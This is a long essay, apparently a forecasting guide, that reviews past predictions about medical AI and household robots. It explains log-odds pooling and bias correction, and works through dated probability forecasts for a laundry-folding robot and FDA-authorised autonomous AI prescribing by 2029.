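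He gave his fullest explanation in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026). He hadn't expected cheaper readings to lead to so many more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked talking to people and only read scans. He now calls his forecast "way early", but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

This explanation is convincing, but nobody can score the new forecast because "in the end" has no date. To keep the 2031 date, a forecaster would have to specify what share of scans AI will read by then and whether a doctor will still sign the report.

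People who knew radiologists' work seem to have made better forecasts. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. Leaders of the Mayo Clinic's radiology department didn't expect AI to replace them. Gans and his co-authors, who studied what radiologists do for a book, identified five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including deciding when to overrule the AI. But reporters have had little reason to look for radiologists who expected to lose their jobs, so these examples may make specialists' forecasts look more accurate than they were.

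### Mammogram software and IBM's Watson

Two older products reached hospitals before anyone had shown that they worked well there. Mousa describes one of them, software from the 1990s that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. It did well in trials, the FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001. By 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of US mammograms.

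Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 ordinary clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018. Someone forecasting from the early trials could have correctly predicted that the software would be authorised and widely used, but would have been wrong to expect it to find more cancers.

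Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had similar trouble in cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM sold a related product to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business. IBM's broadest promises about cancer care were too optimistic about how well Watson would work in practice, but they had no clear deadline from which to measure a timing error.

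### Medical forecasts that were too slow

In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said this had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. His remark is weaker evidence than written forecasts, because he was describing in hindsight what people would have predicted.

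The closest scored forecast to one about medical exams is the 2022 tournament's forecast for MMLU, a test that covers several medical subjects among many others. Both experts and superforecasters had thought the actual result unlikely. Scores on MedQA, which is entirely medical, also rose quickly over the following year.

It is too early to say whether AI is progressing faster in surgery than forecast. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a surgeon's job by about 2053. In 2025, a robot from Johns Hopkins University completed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human help. This is an impressive test result, but the organs were on a bench and didn't bleed, and the forecast covered all of a surgeon's work.

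### Dates for AI-discovered drugs

In 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner began human trials of a drug designed with AI to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. They later dropped the drug. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. A year later, Isomorphic was aiming for the end of 2026.

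The forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2025) asked a much more specific question: how many new drugs would Insilico Medicine have announced as entering an FDA-registered Phase 3 trial by 30 September 2025? Only drugs identified with the company's AI counted. The answer was almost certainly zero, since Insilico didn't announce a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, its most advanced drug, until July 2026.

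A forecast based on ordinary trial lengths would have come close to that date. Insilico announced the start of Phase 2 in July 2023, three years before Phase 3. That gap is close to the median Phase 2 length Wong and colleagues found for drugs in general. This is only one drug, but it gives no reason to expect AI-discovered drugs to get through trials faster.

Counts of these drugs also depend on the definition. One panellist in a 2025 survey wrote that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started Phase 3. A few months later, *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker*, a news aggregator, counted about 15 in Phase 3. The two probably differed mainly on how much AI has to contribute for a drug to count as AI-discovered, so a question about "the first AI-discovered drug" has to specify this in its resolution criteria.

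### The expert panel's medical forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey run in August and September of that year, asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs.

| Group | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | Similar | Similar | 45% |
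| Public | Similar | Similar | 15% |

Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn a larger share of revenue than the experts did, though they were usually the less optimistic group on the panel. But the experts disagreed among themselves even more than they did with the superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a quarter of the experts expected these drugs to bring in most of the revenue in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

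None of these forecasts is due yet, but the one for 2027 looks too high. The question counts drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. Even if such a drug had entered trials at the start of 2024, the median development time of 8.3 years would put its approval in 2032. Rentosertib might not count, because it was already starting Phase 2 in July 2023. Some panellists mentioned the chance of an early blockbuster, but these forecasts are medians, and a small chance of huge sales is a good reason to raise an average but shouldn't move a median much above zero.

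The panel's forecast for medical research may be easier to reach. The median expert expected about 30% of medical papers to involve AI in 2030, up from about 3% in 2022. The public expected about 21%. Some panellists expected a lower count because researchers might use AI so routinely that they stop mentioning it in their abstracts.

One mathematics forecast from the same survey has effectively resolved. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. By Todd's account, AI did so in September 2026, which gives the experts a Brier score of 0.81. They may still be overestimating how soon AI-discovered drugs will be sold, even though they badly underestimated AI in mathematics.

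In June and July 2026 the panel also made longer forecasts about health, each under slow and rapid AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' medians:

| Outcome | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
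| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in reducing these deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep them high. At most one of the two forecasts for each outcome can be scored, since progress will not be both slow and rapid.

### Errors at each stage

The record gives some support to the idea that medical AI passes tests early and reaches widespread use late.

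| Stage | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | AI beats radiologists at one condition by 2021 | Right, with about four years to spare |
| Test result | AI beats most radiologists at one kind of scan by 2021 | About five years too early |
| Test result | Exam questions in many subjects | Too pessimistic |
| Test result | Protein structure | Too pessimistic, judging by later comments |
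| Field performance | Mammogram software finds more cancer | Wrong |
| Field performance | Watson improves cancer care | Too optimistic |
| Authorisation | No dated forecast | Unknown |
| Widespread use | AI replaces radiologists by 2021 | At least five years too early |

The evidence that medical AI comes into use later than forecast rests on a single case, Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Others agreed with him, including the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, who said in 2017 that radiologists would soon be out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*. But the two men were wrong for much the same reasons, so their forecasts count as little more than one. The evidence that test results arrive earlier than forecast is slightly broader. Three cases support it and one contradicts it, though two of the three have little to do with treating patients.

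These cases provide no evidence that authorisation comes late. In 2018, less than two years after Hinton's speech, the FDA allowed IDx-DR to work without a doctor, and by February 2026 it had listed 1,041 AI devices for radiology. Utah authorised AI prescription renewals before anyone had finished a field trial.

The 1990s mammogram software came into widespread use before evidence on its performance was available. Medicare paid radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram to use it, but today it pays nothing for a scan that AI reads alone. Two cases are too few to show that payment decides how fast medical AI spreads, but anyone forecasting when AI will report chest X-rays without a doctor should check Medicare's payment rules before looking at more test scores.

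## Combining the methods in one forecast

The scored forecasts in the last three sections give a rough idea of when to trust each forecasting method.

| Method | Stage it suits | Typical error | What its record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Test results, and the growth of a service that already runs | Too slow when a field speeds up | Individual forecasters failed to beat it in the 2022 tournament. It was too low by a factor of two for software time horizons in 2026 and by a factor of three for Tesla's driving. |
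| Expert elicitation | Authorisation and widespread use, where there is often no trend to extend | Assuming an outdated pace, or overlooking obstacles outside the expert's field | A median of many forecasts is better than one person's. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. |
| Benchmark tracking | Test results | Treating a test score as field performance | It can show how close a system is to passing a test. Mammogram software did well in trials and then found no more cancer in ordinary clinics. |

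None of the three is well suited to field performance. Pilots such as Penda's are better evidence for that stage.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, could supply another forecast. There seems to be little evidence from scored forecasts of how well they predict robotics or medicine, so a market price deserves no more weight than any other forecast.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 survey about ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. But some superforecasters thought an early win would mean little, because many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. Many AI systems also enter, so one could win by luck. On questions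 taken from prediction markets, the superforecasters' error score was still about a third lower than the best AI system's. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument. But its point about the questions matters here, because most of those scored so far were short-term and rich in data, unlike a forecast about robots in 2029.

### Pooling by log-odds

Suppose three methods estimate the probability of an event at 60%, 30% and 20%. To pool these estimates, a forecaster converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), averages the log-odds and converts the average back to a probability.

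| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Pooled: 0.35 | 0.54 | −0.61 |

The ordinary average is 37%, so the choice hardly matters here, but it matters much more when one forecast is extreme. Forecasts of 1%, 30% and 40% average 24%, but pool to about 12%. Giving the extreme forecast this much influence helps if the person who gave 1% knows something decisive, and hurts if she is overconfident. A forecast of exactly 0% would force the pooled result to 0% regardless of the other forecasts, so forecasters should avoid it.

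Pooling by log-odds also gives the same answer whether you update on new evidence before or after pooling, provided everyone agrees on how strongly the evidence favours the event. With ordinary averages, the order changes the result. *Support for geometric pooling* (2020) points out another problem with ordinary averages. If the forecasters started from the same beliefs, then except in trivial cases, an average that gives each of them some weight can't match what an ideal reasoner would conclude from hearing all their forecasts. The theoretical case for pooling by log-odds isn't settled, though. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, examine two arguments for this family of methods, raise several objections to one and amend the other.

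Forecasts should be pooled only if they are about the same event, so a 90% chance that AI can treat a disease shouldn't be pooled with forecasts of whether a regulator will allow it to do so. And if two methods rely on the same data, pooling their forecasts counts those data twice.

### Why correcting for past bias is risky

Some forecasters multiply the pooled log-odds by a number above 1, which moves the forecast further from 50%. They reason that each person has only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than any one member. But published estimates of the best multiplier range from about 1.2 to 3.9. Multiplying by 1.2 would change a 35% forecast to 32%, while multiplying by 3.9 would change it to 8%.

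Correcting for a past tendency to be early or late is just as fragile. One group of researchers in the 2016 survey gave the four physical milestones chances of 90%, 50%, 50% and 50%, for an expected 2.4 successes. Only the race happened. To bring the expected number down to one, a forecaster would have to divide all the odds by about six, and the same correction would turn a new 50% forecast into 14%. If one more milestone had happened, dividing by 1.6 would be enough, and the new forecast would become 38%. If a strict judge rejected the race because the robot ran a half-marathon instead of 5 kilometres, there would be no successes, and no correction would be large enough.

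A correction that depends so heavily on one judge's decision is worse than no correction, so the two forecasts below use the uncorrected pooled probabilities.

### How a superforecaster starts

Dan Mayland described his routine to the Forecasting Research Institute. He studies the wording, checks that the base rate measures the same thing as the question, looks at the trend, and then does a "pre-mortem", in which he imagines that his forecast failed and asks why.

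A question's wording can matter more than everything else in the forecast. Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, because the question required acceptance by the institute that awards the prize, which waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't meet that condition by the end of 2027. So the experts' 10% forecast, which looked badly wrong in the previous section, will earn a very good score if the panel applies the institute's rule.

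### First forecast: a robot that folds laundry

The event to forecast is a household robot folding laundry in unseen homes at 90% reliability by the end of 2029. On a loose reading, this has already happened. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the US robotics company Sunday reports that its wheeled robot, Memo, folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had not been trained in. The median garment took 2 minutes 13 seconds.

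Learning from people seems to explain why the robot works in new places. Sunday pretrained its model on sensor recordings of human activity, then trained it further on folding. Without the pretraining, the model succeeded in 96% of attempts in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With the full pretraining, it succeeded in 100% of attempts in both, though each of those figures is based on only 50 attempts.

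There are good reasons not to accept 99.1% as the answer. The test left out socks and underwear, and its nine scored garment types didn't include sheets or towels. Sunday's own annotators graded the test, although they fixed their rules beforehand and a second person checked each grade. humanoid.guide, a website about humanoid robots, points out that all the figures come from the company's own evaluation.

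Sunday has since tested the robot with real users. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions across 20 homes in autumn 2026. It worked without a remote operator 99.8% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many sessions needed help or how many garments Memo folded badly. But at July's speed, 0.2% of the time would be about nine minutes in total. If more than a tenth of the sessions needed help, the average intervention would have lasted about 40 seconds or less.

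A family cares about whole loads, and the average session had about 15 garments. If each fold succeeds 99.1% of the time and failures are independent, Memo finishes about 87% of such loads without a mistake. With only seven failures in the data, the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. So the robot's success rate could already be above 90% or well below it, depending on whether we count single garments or whole loads.

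The resolution criteria therefore need to be stricter. An independent tester has to publish results from at least 30 homes that the robot had never seen. The robot must finish 90% of 15-item loads that include shirts, trousers, towels and sheets, with no remote operator and no training on those homes. It can leave socks in a pile.

**Trend.** To raise its success rate from 87% to 90% of loads, the robot must cut failed folds from about 0.9% to 0.7%. In Sunday's tests with its better data, failures fell from 24.4% to 7.7% as pretraining data quadrupled. At that rate, the robot needs about 1.4 times as much data. At the much slower average rate that Sartor and Thompson found for unfamiliar tasks, it needs about six times as much. Three years is probably enough for either increase.

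**Benchmark.** Sunday's test closely resembles the event but leaves out sheets and towels. Nikitas (2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*) reports that the French company Gobano Robotics announced a 99.5% success rate for its towel-folding robot in an industrial laundry. This suggests that robots can fold towels, but not that they can do it on an unfamiliar bed.

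AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance that robots would be able to do laundry by 2033. The question specified a robot as fast as a shop employee, so they would probably have given an earlier date for a slower one.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trend: a robot can do it by the end of 2029 | 90% | Judgement, from Sunday's data |
| Benchmark: the same | 85% | Judgement, allowing for sheets and self-grading |
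| Experts: the same | 60% | Judgement, from a survey about a faster robot |
| Pooled | 81% | Calculation |
| An independent tester shows it in time, if a robot can do it | 80% | Judgement |
| Final forecast | 65% | Calculation |

The 80% is the hardest number to defend because testing in 30 homes is expensive. Robots that anyone can buy should help. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics opened preorders for its Isaac 1 at $7,999 and 1X's humanoid, Neo, costs $20,000. But these products could still fail, as earlier ones did. 三北 recounts that the company behind Laundroid, a $16,000 folding machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and that FoldiMate appeared at trade shows but never reached customers.

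The trend and benchmark estimates also depend heavily on Sunday's results. If they are counted as one estimate instead of two, the pooled figure falls to 77% and the final forecast to 61%.

The probability depends even more on the wording. If the company's own count of garments were enough, the forecast would be close to 100%. For the stricter field criterion given earlier, which requires 100 paying households, three months of overnight loads and an outside audit, 45% seems reasonable, though that figure is also a judgement.

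### Second forecast: AI that diagnoses and prescribes

The second event is a US authorisation, by the end of 2029, for AI to diagnose and prescribe for a common chronic disease without physician review. If the definition is read loosely, this too may be about to happen. Acne often lasts for years, and Utah's pilot lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions. After the first 100 patients, no doctor has to approve a prescription in advance.

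A stricter rule would require an AI device to have FDA authorisation for a disease such as heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes. The device's approved use must include judging whether the disease is present or getting worse, and starting or changing a prescription. The device must not need a physician to approve its decisions first, but another AI system may supervise it.

This rule excludes state pilots and permission to use a device while its review is pending. The second exclusion could matter because Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal pilot that lets medical AI reach patients before it is proven safe.

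The best-documented way the event could happen is through ADVOCATE, a programme run by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. ARPA-H has chosen three teams, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, to build AI agents that look after people with heart failure between appointments. Stanford University is building a second AI system to watch for unsafe recommendations, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems.

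ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the call for proposals, says the agent will autonomously manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions. But a doctor must first "prescribe" the agent to the patient, usually after diagnosing the disease. An agent that detects worsening heart failure and raises a dose would satisfy the rule above. If the rule required the AI to make the original diagnosis, ADVOCATE might not count, and the forecast should fall to perhaps 7%.

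Each team must apply to the FDA within 24 months of its contract. If the contracts date from about mid-2026, applications are due around mid-2028. A De Novo review of median length, 372 days, would then end in mid-2029, only about six months before the deadline. If the FDA instead requires premarket approval, a review of the recent average length, 599 days, would end in early 2030.

Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that the original plan was for 39 months, including FDA approval, which would have ended around September 2029. ARPA-H now describes a four-year programme. The agency is working with the FDA from the start, which should prevent some delays. But programme manager Haider Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor", only a technology with a specific use, and the head of the American Medical Association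 raised serious safety concerns about care without clear physician oversight.

Expert forecasts are scarce. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) reports a LinkedIn poll about when the FDA might allow AI to prescribe without human intervention. Of 348 people, 36% answered never and 34% answered within two to five years. If the second group's dates are spread evenly, about 13% of all respondents expect it between October 2028 and the end of 2029. Some others may have chosen an earlier date. The share of people who pick a date isn't a probability, and the poll sampled followers of a medical technology writer rather than a panel of regulators. Mesko expects narrow uses first and thinks gathering the evidence will take years.

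| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least one ADVOCATE team applies by September 2028 | 60% | Judgement, from the contract terms |
| The FDA authorises it by the end of 2029, if so | 45% | Judgement, from past review times |
| The authorisation lets the AI act without prior physician approval, if so | 70% | Judgement |
| All three | 19% | Calculation |
| Another developer gets there, if ADVOCATE doesn't | 7% | Judgement |
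| Estimate from the schedule | 25% | Calculation |
| Estimate from experts | 15% | Judgement, from a weak poll |
| Pooled forecast | 20% | Calculation |

This pool leaves out benchmark tracking. AI already does well in many simulated consultations, but a forecaster can't turn that into a probability that the FDA will finish a review on time.

FDA authorisation also wouldn't settle who may prescribe. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a bill in Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the FDA approved it and the state authorised it. A forecast about patients receiving prescriptions from AI would need another stage for legal permission to prescribe.

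### When a stronger language model appears

A forecaster can update on a new model, as on a benchmark score, by multiplying her old odds by the likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the result if the event will happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event won't. If she estimates those chances at 60% and 50%, the ratio is 1.2. If she estimates them at 60% and 20%, it is 3.

| Forecast before the new model | With a ratio of 1.2 | With a ratio of 3 |
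|---|---|---|
| The 35% from the pooling example | 39% | 62% |
| Laundry robot, 65% | 69% | 85% |
| AI prescribing, 20% | 23% | 43% |

Both forecasts already assume that language models will keep improving. A model that arrives on schedule with the expected scores therefore has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change either forecast, however impressive it is. The next table suggests what would justify a larger ratio, with numbers that are judgements.

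| Ratio | Laundry robot | AI prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | The model is well ahead of the trend in coding and planning, but nobody has tested it on laundry. | The model makes far fewer dangerous errors than expected in simulated consultations, including emergencies. |
| 3 | An independent laboratory finds that the model can fold mixed loads in unfamiliar homes, sheets included, without new recordings of movement. | The FDA lets developers put the model into a system that has already been through trials, without repeating them, and a trial of that system shows that it manages patients as safely as doctors do. |

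Memo learns mainly from recordings of people, and a better chatbot doesn't add to them, so strong coding scores get only 1.2. Robot ratings jumped in autumn 2026, when general models overtook specialised ones at some tasks within weeks, so it makes sense to look for evidence in the second row. But in the humanoid test, the same models didn't get any laundry into a washing machine.

For prescribing, the evidence that would justify a 3 is mostly about regulation and patients. A better model can help produce that evidence, but a model released in 2028 might come too late for any application that the FDA could decide on by the end of 2029.

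Small updates can add up to a large mistake. If the forecaster multiplies her odds by 1.2 for each of five new language models, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.5 and her probability rises from 35% to 57%, with no new test results from robots. Before each update, she should ask whether the last one already covered the same evidence.

### Signs that the forecasts are going wrong

A pre-mortem for the laundry forecast produces a few likely causes of failure. Fitted sheets might prove much harder than shirts. Failures might cluster in certain homes, and 20 homes are too few to reveal this. Even if Memo worked well in all 20, it could still fail in about one home in seven. Or companies might sell so many robots that none sees a reason to pay for an independent test. For prescribing, the most likely cause is a delay of a few months, followed by a serious injury in a state pilot that makes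 the FDA more cautious.

It helps to decide in advance how much each sign should change the forecast. The forecast if the sign appears and the forecast if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is, have to average out to the present forecast, or the present forecast is already wrong.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, an independent test of any size finds a robot completing 90% of mixed loads in unseen homes | 50% | 85% | 45% |
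| By September 2028, an ADVOCATE team applies to the FDA | 60% | 30% | 5% |

For laundry, half of 85% plus half of 45% gives the original 65%. For prescribing, 60% of 30% plus 40% of 5% gives 20%. The figures used in both calculations are judgements.

Some signs will come sooner. ARPA-H plans to drop some teams after about a year, and if it drops all but one in 2027, the September 2028 application would become less likely. A robot company's switch from reporting results by load to reporting them by garment would also be a bad sign.

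### When to score them

The forecaster should write down both probabilities and the full resolution criteria in December 2026, then revise the probabilities every June and December until the deadline. That gives six forecasts for each event, which she can score in January 2030.

She should score the December 2026 forecasts separately from later ones, because forecasting is much easier shortly before the deadline. If a robot passes the laundry test in time, the 65% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.12, and otherwise 0.42. The 20% forecast for prescribing gets 0.64 if the authorisation comes and 0.04 if it doesn't. She should also keep the separate estimates from trends, benchmarks and experts, and score each against the event it was about. The laundry estimates were about whether a robot could do the task, so she should score them on that even if nobody ran the 30-home test.

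Two outcomes are too few to show whether she is well calibrated, so she also needs questions that resolve sooner. For 2027, she could ask whether Weave delivers its robots on time, whether Sunday publishes success rates for whole loads, whether Utah extends its pilots, and which ADVOCATE teams keep their funding. Twenty such questions a year would give about 60 results by the end of 2029.

If an event happens early, the forecaster should enter 100% for the remaining dates and include them in the average. Otherwise, her score would cover only the earliest and hardest forecasts if a robot passed in 2027, but all six if it never passed.
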